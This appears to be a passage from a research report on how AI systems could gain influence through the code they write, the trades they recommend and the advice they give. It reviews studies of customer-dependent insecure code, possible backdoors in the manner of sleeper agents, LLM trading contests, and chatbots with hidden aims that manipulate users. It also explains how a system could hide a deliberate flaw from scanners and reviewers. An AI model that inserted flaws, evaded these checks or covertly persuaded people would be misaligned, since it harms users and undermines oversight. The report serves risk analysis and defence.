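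Hirundo used a stricter measure in October 2026. It asked a small version of Qwen3-Coder hundreds of times to build the same web service, with a sign-up page, a login and storage for each user's private text. It then ran the apps and attacked them with BaxBench, a public benchmark with ready-made exploits. An app counted as hackable only if at least one attack worked, so the test needed no AI judge. Hirundo also ran the model itself, so no hidden filter in an online service could have changed the code.

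Each named customer had 190 apps. Attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. If the apps are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap is about 1 to 21 percentage points. *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, also covers the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group. Almost 47 per cent of them let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets, compared with about 37 per cent of those for neutral customers.

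The gap remained when the model was told to follow security practices, with 74 per cent of the US contractor's apps hackable, compared with 59 per cent of the neutral customers'. The three headline results use different pairs of customers and two measures of failure. The more such combinations there are to choose from, the more likely some will pass a significance test by chance.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that Hirundo also chose the web service from a sample of 11 tasks because it showed the clearest gap. The 11-point difference is therefore a poor guide to the gap on an ordinary task. The article reports no outside replication as of 1 November, and Antipov reports that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. Both companies also have commercial interests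 in this area. Booz Allen offers AI evaluation, and Hirundo repairs open-weight models and published a modified Qwen3-Coder alongside its results.

Hirundo's 19 per cent relative increase isn't directly comparable with Booz Allen's 130 per cent for Qwen3-Coder, because Hirundo measured the share of apps that failed and Booz Allen used a score that counts flaws. That score can more than double, but Hirundo's failure rate started at 59 per cent, so it could rise by at most 69 per cent in relative terms.

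### How often ordinary AI code is flawed

The baseline failure rate matters more to most buyers than the gap between customers. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026), a security newsletter, notes that in Hirundo's results even the customer with the lowest failure rate received apps that failed more than half the time, so anyone using the code would need other checks.

*SECDRIFT* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) examined whether naming an industry in the prompt changes the security of code. It gave seven models nine short programming tasks, each inviting a different kind of flaw. It adapted the tasks to eight sectors, including defence, government, healthcare and nuclear power, and generated each program five times. Six of the models produced code. Two automatic scanners flagged 14.0 per cent of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4 per cent of those from industry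 prompts. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24), and none of the eight sectors differed significantly from neutral.

The industry prompts also dropped a worked example and sometimes changed the task, so the researchers added a cleaner comparison that only replaced general words with industry terms. The scanners flagged 13.2 per cent of those programs, very close to the neutral rate. They flagged 10.5 per cent of the programs from prompts about online shopping and education, two sectors outside the study's list of critical infrastructure. Any small effect seems to come from detailed prompts in general rather than from sensitive industries.

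The choice of model had a more consistent effect than the sector. Among the five models that answered every prompt, the rates ranged from 11.6 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick to 16.1 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. This 4.5-point range is only slightly wider than the 4.0-point range between sectors, but the differences between models persisted across conditions, while those between sectors were within the noise.

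These results count against the broad claim that any mention of a sensitive customer makes AI code much less secure, but they don't refute CrowdStrike or Hirundo. The study's sector prompts were not designed to compare customers from rival countries, which is the variable the other tests changed. For a single sector, the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 9 points or more, slightly larger than CrowdStrike's Tibet gap. It also relied on scanners, which are poor at finding the access flaw in Hirundo's apps.

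How often AI code is insecure depends heavily on the task and the measure. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 19 per cent with CrowdStrike's AI judge but only 1.8 per cent with Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's scanners, partly because it produced code for just 43 per cent of their prompts. Hirundo's much higher figures come from whole web apps written by a small model, and are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

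Some flaws appear no matter who the customer is. In one of the nine tasks, which involved loading saved data, the scanners flagged all 25 programs written from the neutral prompt. The models tended to use pickle, a Python format that can run hidden commands when a program opens a file from an untrusted source. Models learn from public code, which contains many old mistakes, and repeat those mistakes.

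Coding agents, which read and edit a project with little supervision, can spread such mistakes further. An agent that adds a function usually follows the style of the code around it. If the older functions never check who owns a record, the new one may not either, which would give the next agent another bad example to follow. Products built on the same model can also share its insecure habits. Luria notes that the coding model in Cursor, a popular programming tool, is built on Kimi, so people can depend on a model they never chose. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the US economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company that discovers one of these habits doesn't know where else to look unless it has a record of which model wrote which code.

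### A gap that one customer cannot see

A single hackable app is almost no evidence that a model treated the customer who ordered it worse than normal. Suppose Hirundo's rates hold, and a US contractor finds that an app it ordered is hackable. The failure rate is 59 per cent if the model treated the contractor normally and 70 per cent if it treated the contractor worse. Someone who initially thought normal and worse treatment equally likely should now put the chance of worse treatment at 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.59), or about 54 per cent.

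The gap becomes visible only in large numbers. Out of 1,000 apps, the contractor would receive about 700 hackable ones, compared with 590 at the lower rate, and nothing would distinguish the extra 110 from the rest. A tester needs roughly 300 apps for each customer to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5 per cent threshold. With Hirundo's 190, the chance is about three in five. Detecting a difference as small as the one between neutral and industry prompts would take about 2,500 programs for each type of prompt.

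However many of its own apps the contractor collected, it could not tell whether their security depended on who asked, because it ordered all of them under the same name. It might learn that 70 per cent are hackable, but not what a Chinese contractor would have received. Someone has to order the same program for different customers and compare the results. A company testing a model before buying it could do this cheaply, but Booz Allen reports that most companies run each prompt only once in acceptance tests.

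A high rate of accidental flaws would also help a system that inserted flaws on purpose, because a reviewer who found one could reasonably attribute it to carelessness. A rare deliberate flaw would stand out more in code with almost no other mistakes.

An isolated system gains little leverage from an ordinary flaw because it can't reach the app to exploit it. Anyone outside who finds the flaw gains that leverage instead, and in Hirundo's leaking apps, that could be any user with an account. The contractor can remove this advantage by finding and fixing the flaw before an attacker discovers it, even without knowing why it's there.

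### What scanners, tests and reviewers catch

A scanner reads code without running it and looks for patterns its rules define as dangerous. It is a natural output filter for code because it uses few enough resources to check every delivery. Scanners work well on flaws with a recognisable form, such as the unsafe use of pickle.

They are much weaker at catching missing code. Many of Hirundo's apps checked that a user was logged in but not that the requested secret belonged to that user. The fix is one extra condition, but a rule that looks for dangerous lines has nothing to match when a necessary line is missing. Hirundo ran the scanner Semgrep on 1,840 apps with a set of rules from Meta. It flagged two, although attacks succeeded against 1,144. Other rules might have done better, but a buyer who relied on that scan would have accepted almost every hackable app.

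Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran measured the same weakness by hand. They read 90 programs from the six of their nine tasks where the scanners had flagged nothing, and found that 24 were vulnerable. Fourteen of the 15 programs that displayed users' text on a web page were open to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker submits text that runs as code in other people's browsers.

Ordinary tests check that a program does what it should. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran ran 184 of their neutral programs, 95.7 per cent passed the tests for their tasks. Hirundo's leaking app would pass a test in which a user stores a secret and reads it back. To catch the leak, a tester has to create a second user and try to read the first user's secret. Attacks like those in BaxBench check for flaws in this way, and a successful one shows that the flaw is real. They don't show whether a program would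 withstand an attack that nobody thought to write.

Human reviewers can consider what a program ought to prevent, including things that no rule or test mentions. But they are slow and don't always agree. The two researchers reached the same verdict on 83 per cent of the 90 programs, and they disagreed mostly about borderline cases, such as passwords stored with a dated method. Reviewers can also use AI to check more code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications (2026)* used several AI agents to audit real applications that people had built largely by prompting a model, then removed duplicate findings and validated the rest. A reviewer who doesn't depend on the model that wrote the code is less likely to miss the same flaws it does.

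A system trying to get a flaw through could exploit these gaps. Scanner rules are often public, and a system that knew them could choose a kind of flaw they miss. In Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study, cross-site scripting would have been a good choice.

Customers can also leave their names out of the prompt, since a model can't treat a US contractor differently if nothing identifies the contractor. This is easy for a single request but difficult with coding agents, which read whole projects. An AI researcher named Heim told Fox News that existing code often begins with a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns it, and that this could be enough to trigger weaker code. Customers would have to remove such notices, along with revealing file names and comments, before the agent read the project.

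### Whether anyone intended the weakness

None of these studies shows that a developer trained a model to write weaker code for certain customers. Booz Allen found no backdoors and says it has no proof that any flaws were intentional. Hirundo acknowledges that it can't tell from its study whether anyone created the gap on purpose, although its blog post compares the model to a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. Heim noted that such training is technically possible, since researchers at Anthropic had demonstrated it. He still thought it implausible that Chinese developers had done it with these triggers, and expected the difference in security to be small in practice.

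CrowdStrike suggests an unintended cause. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to comply could teach it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which might then affect its code. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

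Hirundo's modified model offers some support for this explanation. The company removed the model's political alignment and says it used no programming tasks or customer descriptions from the experiment. On Hirundo's own 500-question test, the share of censored or biased answers fell from 46.6 to 4.0 per cent. The gap between the contractors also almost disappeared, with 56 per cent of the American contractor's apps and 55 per cent of the Chinese contractor's hackable.

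But the altered model also wrote safer code for neutral customers. When their prompts included the security instruction, the share of hackable apps fell from 59 to 48 per cent, so the model's political training may not have been the only thing that changed. The anoni.net article also reports that one significant gap remained, between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as the effect having moved from the country to the type of organisation. The words "defence contractor" may simply lead the model to imitate a different kind of code.

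The flaws are weak evidence that nobody planted them. Somebody who wanted secret access to American systems would prefer a flaw that only they could use, and the leaking apps are open to any user. But a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake is easier to deny.

It is even harder to establish whether a model had an aim of its own. Booz Allen's closest evidence is a single case, in which MiniMax received a task involving missile data. It cited a rule against military work in its written reasoning, then produced unusually faulty code anyway. The published passage contains no plan to weaken the program, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a model's reasoning doesn't always match what it does next. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote a detailed plan for helping a Falun Gong group and then refused the request.

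The evidence supports the narrower finding that the security of a model's code can vary with the recipient. Hirundo's attacks demonstrate this best, but only for one small model and one task. The cause matters mainly because it affects how a developer should respond. Retraining may remove an accidental association, but someone who planted a trigger deliberately could replace it with one that the existing tests don't cover.

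## Trades placed on an AI system's word

An isolated AI system can't trade, but it can recommend a trade to someone with an account. Suppose a fund manager gives the system a file of share prices and company accounts, and it recommends buying 40,000 shares in a small manufacturer. The manager agrees, a broker sends the order to an exchange, the purchase pushes up the share price, and the fund later sells at a profit or a loss. The system's output is only a company name and a number of shares, so there is no code to scan for flaws. The effect of the recommendation depends on how much money people trade on it.

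### From a recommendation to a profit

A recommendation gives the AI system no influence unless the manager acts on it. The size of the order then depends on whose money it is. The same advice might lead a hobbyist to trade a thousand dollars and a pension fund to trade a hundred million.

The price change affects people who never saw the recommendation. Other traders may take a rising price as a sign that somebody has good information, and lenders may treat the manufacturer as a safer borrower. Usually nobody gains lasting leverage at this step, because traders who think the price is too high will sell.

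The account's owner keeps the profit, so the system can gain only reliance on its advice. That reliance can grow much faster than the profit. If a fund invests $5 million on the system's advice and earns 20 per cent, it makes $1 million. An impressed manager might then commit $20 million the next year, and the system's next recommendation would guide four times as much money.

An owner can also come to rely on a system that has only been lucky. A system with no skill and an even chance of making money each quarter has a 1 in 32 chance of five profitable quarters in a row. An owner who tries 32 such systems, each trading independently, has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that was profitable in all five.

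Owners may also come to rely on a system because it is cheap. An article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金*, describes Bracket22, a firm through which Brian Kelly trades his own money. Kelly estimates that his previous fund, with seven or eight employees, cost about $5 million a year to run. At Bracket22 he works alone with four AI agents, which cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year. One agent looks for flaws in the others' ideas, and Kelly makes the final decision. He has not published his returns, but the savings give him a reason to keep the agents even if their advice is no better than his old team's.

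### Tests with real money

Several groups have let language models trade with real money. These models read live prices and placed their own orders, so they weren't isolated, but the results give some idea of how good their decisions were.

In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency in a contest called Alpha Arena. Four lost money, including ChatGPT, which lost 63 per cent (Protos, *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*). Alibaba's Qwen did best, gaining 22 per cent (新浪网, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？*, 2026). In a second run, eight models traded US technology stocks (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on events such as elections and the weather.

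| Test | Models and money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first run (2025) | Six models, $10,000 each | Two gained and four lost, from +22% to −63% |
| Alpha Arena, second run (2025) | Eight models, $10,000 in each of four contests | 6 of 32 results profitable, about a third of the money lost |
| Prediction Arena on Kalshi (2026) | Six models, $10,000 each, for 57 days | All lost, from −16% to −31% |
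| Prediction Arena on Polymarket (2026) | The same six, for four weeks | Average loss of 1.1%, though one model never traded |

Many of the models traded too often or bet too much. In one contest of the second Alpha Arena, the most successful model made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. A model can predict well and still take dangerous risks. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) describes a simulated test in which the investment firm Elm Wealth showed models old front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* and asked them to trade without seeing how markets had reacted. Claude beat human players in 76 per cent of about 200 sessions, although it may have remembered some of the outcomes from its training data.

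In that test, the models' average stock positions were 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a fall of 8.3 per cent wipes out the account, and US stocks have moved by more than 9 per cent in a day seven times since 2000.

Success in one contest was a poor predictor of success in the next. A DeepSeek model came second in the first Alpha Arena, but a later version came last of ten in a six-week test on live currency markets, losing 15 per cent, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests and found that the median model made money in only two.

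All these tests were short and used models from 2025 and early 2026, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. They may also leave out the best trading systems. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argued that people whose AI strategies work will keep quiet about them.

### Fair prices and bubbles in simulated markets

A $10,000 account is too small to move most prices, so researchers use simulations to study markets in which language models do much of the trading. Three such studies from 2026 reached different results.

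*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that language models pushed prices towards true value. The traders saw the current price and a signal of the asset's true value, which started at $100, rose to $120 and then fell to $90. The researchers replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one language model. The more copies they added, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only language models trading, the average gap was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model.

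Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, left the traders to work out the value themselves. In each market, six copies of a model forecast an asset's price over 50 periods and earned points for accuracy. The price in each period was

p = (f + 3) / 1.05

where f is the average forecast for the next period, 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. The fair price is 3 / 0.05 = 60. But if all six traders keep forecasting 100, the price is 98.1, and each of them earns about 1,204 of a possible 1,300 points. A lone trader who forecasts 60 in that market earns nothing. As with the self-confirming profit forecasts, it pays to agree with everyone else.

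Five of the 15 models produced bubbles, which the researchers defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Four of the five did so in every run. Three other models, from Google and OpenAI, kept the price at or very near 60, and the remaining seven did neither. In the original version of this experiment, which used human players, five of six groups produced bubbles.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two produced bubbles on their own, but bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs. Models that had kept to the fair price abandoned it when others followed a trend. In markets with five copies of a bubble-forming Qwen model, Gemini-3-Flash began to predict what the other traders would forecast. It earned 536 points per period, while the Qwen traders earned 388, and it made the price swings worse.

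In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran an auction in which 20 copies of a model traded shares with a constant fair value of 14. Across the 14 models they tested, the average squared gap between price and fair value ranged from 0.001 for DeepSeek V3 to 113.8 for Llama 3.1 70B, whose prices were typically off by almost 11. The newer Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.05. They could also shrink or enlarge bubbles by changing the prompt to discourage or encourage particular biases.

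The results differ partly because the markets differ. GPT-4o Mini produced some of the worst mispricing in Ouyang and Sui's auction, with a score of 106, but no bubbles in the forecasting market of Saxena and colleagues. Ross and colleagues made the task easier by displaying the true value, but the benefit disappeared when they added commentary to every trader's prompt claiming that this figure was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its baseline.

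The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured whether the models followed instructions. It still shows that traders who would otherwise correct prices can distort them if they all read the same misleading source.

### Traders that people cannot interpret

People can learn from a price only if they have some idea why it moved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) considers a market where AI traders make it impossible for people to learn from prices. The paper, written for the August 2026 Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, is a theoretical account of an adverse scenario. Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, calls its policy ideas speculative and thinks AI's advantages for finance will probably outweigh the risks.

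Brunnermeier is concerned with asymmetric understanding, in which one party can anticipate how the other will respond, but the second party's best account of the first is systematically wrong. Economists usually study asymmetric information, in which one party knows facts that another doesn't. For example, two bond traders may disagree about the next interest-rate decision because they have seen different figures, but each knows what the other means by a rate rise.

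Language models learn from a vast amount of writing about how people think and trade. People have no comparable source for learning how a model makes decisions, because its decision rule is a large set of numbers, produced by training, that nobody can yet reliably translate into human concepts. The reasons a model gives for a trade may not be the real ones.

Brunnermeier's example is a 2016 game of Go in which commentators took a move by the program AlphaGo for a mistake. The move later helped AlphaGo win, and the asymmetry disappeared once experts worked out the reason for it. Asymmetric understanding therefore requires a trader that others can't interpret but that understands the people it deals with and adapts to them, so an erratic system doesn't qualify.

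The models that lost a third of their money in Alpha Arena are poor candidates. Gemini-3-Flash came closer when it profited by predicting other traders. But those traders were copies of a weaker model, and Gemini-3-Flash described its strategy in words the researchers could follow.

In Brunnermeier's scenario, people who can't explain a fall in price are reluctant to buy, so the price falls further. Regulators would normally respond with a trading halt or a kill switch, which cuts traders off completely. Brunnermeier argues that the protection these offer is partly an illusion, because AI traders could learn to trigger halts on purpose or position themselves for the reopening.

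Using a kill switch to halt automated trading could do more harm than the trading itself. Automated traders provide most of the standing offers to buy and sell, and those offers would vanish. Other investors would lose the trades that hedge them against losses, and lenders would demand more collateral. If human traders could no longer take over, the authorities might be unable to use the switch.

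A manager can stop using an isolated adviser simply by no longer asking it questions, but the fund still holds everything it bought on the system's advice. If nobody understands which positions protect against losses on others, the fund could increase its losses by selling them in the wrong order.

Brunnermeier's main proposal is to divide the market into one part for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI part failed, regulators could switch it off and let essential trading move to the slower part, where people would have kept their skills. In normal times, however, each part would have fewer buyers and sellers than an undivided market. The division would also do little to keep out an isolated system's advice, because a person who types in its recommendations looks like any other human trader.

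### Limits on orders

Brokers and trading firms already have filters between a decision to trade and the exchange. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it. In the European Union, detailed rules for algorithmic trading have applied since 2018. Between them, the two sets of rules cover four main kinds of limit:

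- An order-size limit rejects an order for too many shares or too much money. It would stop a manager who typed 400,000 shares instead of 40,000.
- A price band, or collar, rejects an order too far from the current price, such as an offer of $80 for an $8 share.
- An exposure limit caps the total a customer or firm can put at risk across many orders.
- A cut-off switch cancels orders that have not yet gone through. The EU rules require firms to have one, but it can't undo completed trades.

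As output filters, these limits stop an oversized order whether it comes from a typing error, a software fault or an AI system with a hidden aim. The US rule also requires the broker to control the checks directly, so neither the customer nor the customer's AI system can loosen them. A system that knew the limits could still recommend several smaller orders, so brokers need to check the combined size of orders.

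The US rule applies to the broker's orders regardless of who or what chose them, but the EU definition of algorithmic trading covers orders whose details a computer determines with little or no human involvement. An order that a manager enters by hand after reading and considering an isolated AI system's recommendation would probably fall outside the EU definition.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had no such limits in place when a software update went wrong in 2012. Before the update went live on 1 August, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old, unused function, which the update accidentally reactivated. The function kept sending orders to the market because it had no working check for when it had bought or sold enough.

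In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, involving 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

A limit on total exposure could have stopped these trades early, whereas a limit on the size of each order would have let most of them through. The SEC's 2013 order against Knight describes an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. For this kind of fault, the EU rules also require a control that disables an automated strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a member of staff turns it back on.

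Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but staff didn't understand the warnings or act on them. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the faulty trading worse. An automatic exposure limit could have stopped the orders before anyone worked out the cause.

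### What an order leaves out

Knight's trades were clearly mistakes. Limits help much less when the trader intended every order but the strategy is bad. An order specifies a share, a quantity and usually a price, but not the reason for the trade. An order to sell 40,000 borrowed shares might protect a fund against a loss elsewhere, or it might be a reckless bet that the price will fall.

Limits on each trade can still allow large losses to build up. In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues let each model put at most 15 per cent of its account into one market, checked that it could pay for every trade and prohibited borrowing. The models still lost between 16 and 31 per cent on Kalshi. A trader who loses 15 per cent of the remaining money five times in a row has stayed within the limit but has only 44 per cent left. A tighter limit would slow such losses, but it would also reduce the gains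 of a trader who was right.

An exposure limit would help with the problem Elm Wealth found, because it would block positions worth 12 times the account even when the model had correctly predicted the market's direction. To judge whether the prediction itself was sound, a reviewer would need the reasoning behind the trade and a long record of results.

Human approval is supposed to provide some of this judgement. In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital began letting its more than one million customers connect chatbots to their accounts. The chatbots can prepare orders but can't withdraw money, and customers must approve each trade. Brunnermeier warns that people who have to approve too many trades will stop examining them. Someone who can't understand a trade approves it blindly, and so becomes liable for it without having real control over it.

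### Many small orders on the same advice

Even a careful customer sees only their own account. Suppose 1,000 investors each follow the same recommendation to buy 20,000 shares of a company, and each has an order limit of 50,000. Every order is within its limit, but together they total 20 million shares, which could be more than normally trade in a day.

Popular chatbots may well point many people to the same shares. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models mostly recommended companies getting a lot of media attention, and favoured large ones whose shares had recently risen. The resulting portfolios were poorly diversified and didn't earn significantly more than comparable shares.

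Independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but shared ones don't. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, make this point about AI systems that shop for people. If their mistakes are not independent, prices may stop reflecting what people want. Ross and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the average mistake across N traders:

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's mistakes and ρ is the correlation between different traders' mistakes. The first term shrinks as the number of traders grows, but the second stays the same.

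These values come from seven models' responses to the same 64 trading scenarios, after removing the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. The variance for one model was 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were added. This implies a correlation of about 0.48. If 1,000 firms each followed a different adviser, and the advisers' mistakes were this closely correlated, the firms' combined error would typically be about 22 times as large as with independent advisers.

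More capable models also made more similar mistakes. This finding is less certain than its significance tests suggest, because the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models and so were not independent.

The trading contests seem to show the opposite. In Alpha Arena's second run, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini would also bet on falling ones, and Qwen would take large positions with borrowed money, even though all three had the same instructions. The two findings are compatible because models can share a tendency to misjudge certain situations and still trade very differently from day to day. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, which removes much of the random variation that would make individual trades differ.

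No single broker can detect when traders across the market are crowding into the same trade on an AI system's advice, because each broker sees only its own customers' orders. An exchange sees many more orders, but not the advice behind them. It can halt trading after a sharp price move, but by then many of the orders have gone through. Supervisors could look for shared advice earlier if firms recorded which model produced each recommendation and what information it had received.

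Brunnermeier suggests requiring traders to use AI systems with different designs, mainly to make collusion harder. Buying models from different companies may not be enough to prevent shared mistakes. Ross and colleagues found no significant difference between pairs of models from the same company and pairs from different companies, but with only 21 pairs, they could easily have missed a real difference.

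## Advice and content that people act on

An AI system's advice about health, work or relationships goes directly to the person who acts on it, with no intermediary who can block it the way a broker can block an investor's order. Often nobody else knows that an AI system was involved. The influence a system gains this way depends first on how often people follow its advice.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The trial recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's most popular models. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed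 a problem said they had followed the model's advice.

In the control group, where the model made suggestions about hobbies, 59.5 per cent of people also followed its advice. Part of the treatment group's higher rate therefore probably reflects people's general readiness to take a suggestion, or to tell a researcher that they did. The stakes made little difference. More than 60 per cent of people followed advice that an automatic grader rated as high-stakes, and 62 per cent of those with the most severe problems did so. Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the rate only from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

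Immediately after the conversation, the advice group had slightly lower well-being than the control group, which had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, there was no difference. The fact that many people follow advice is therefore poor evidence that the advice is good.

### An adviser with a hidden incentive

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when someone tells a model to favour particular advice, which nobody did with GPT-4o in the AISI trial. In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people choosing freely would take a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

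The detection score below is the average share of a participant's suspicions that were correct. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
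| Same instructions, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position alone made little difference, but people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often with a chatbot instructed to persuade them as with the search engine. The chatbot had less effect when it hid its intent, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as with the search engine, and 85 per cent of them noticed no bias. The 5.7-point drop with labels could be due to chance.

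Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. Most people who had kept a book still wanted it. Whether to keep a free e-book is a minor decision, though, and people may resist persuasion more when the stakes are higher.

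*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 233 participants on choices that were more serious, but hypothetical. In scenarios about emotional problems, 42.3 per cent of people moved towards a harmful option after talking to an assistant with a hidden aim, compared with 12.8 per cent after talking to a neutral one. In scenarios about purchases, about 60 per cent did so after talking to an assistant with a hidden aim. The paper gives both 28.3 and 35.8 per cent for the neutral assistant in these scenarios, but the gap is large either way. Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics barely raised these rates, so whoever sets the aim needs no expertise in manipulation.

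In both trials, the researchers wrote the hidden aim into the chatbot's instructions. The results show what a shop or an employer could do with such a model and how little its users would notice. Neither trial tested whether a model would acquire an aim of its own.

### How long persuasion lasts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger trial, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. One version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In an earlier round with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

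Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which worked 27 per cent better than simply telling them to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that the participants were all in the UK, were paid and knew in advance that they were in a study, so a real campaign might have less effect.

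A later trial, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), followed participants for longer. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world-champion debaters, in almost 19,000 conversations. Elite debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models also raised far more for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

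People can act on an opinion before it fades, and the action may be hard to undo. In two experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The kinds of conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI system or owner trying to get people to act may therefore gain more by finding sympathisers than by converting opponents.

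### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI's customers are a long-running example of sympathisers taking action. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that there was no notice period. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions on Reddit the next day, the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest recurring theme. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some customers cancelled their subscriptions.

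Altman gave in that same day and promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, it was back by default for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users did not get it back. In a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*, Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology.

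The second removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT lasted. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 29 January 2026 and set it for 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. The company said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If ChatGPT had 800 million users, an estimate that Luettgau and colleagues cite, that would still be 800,000 people.

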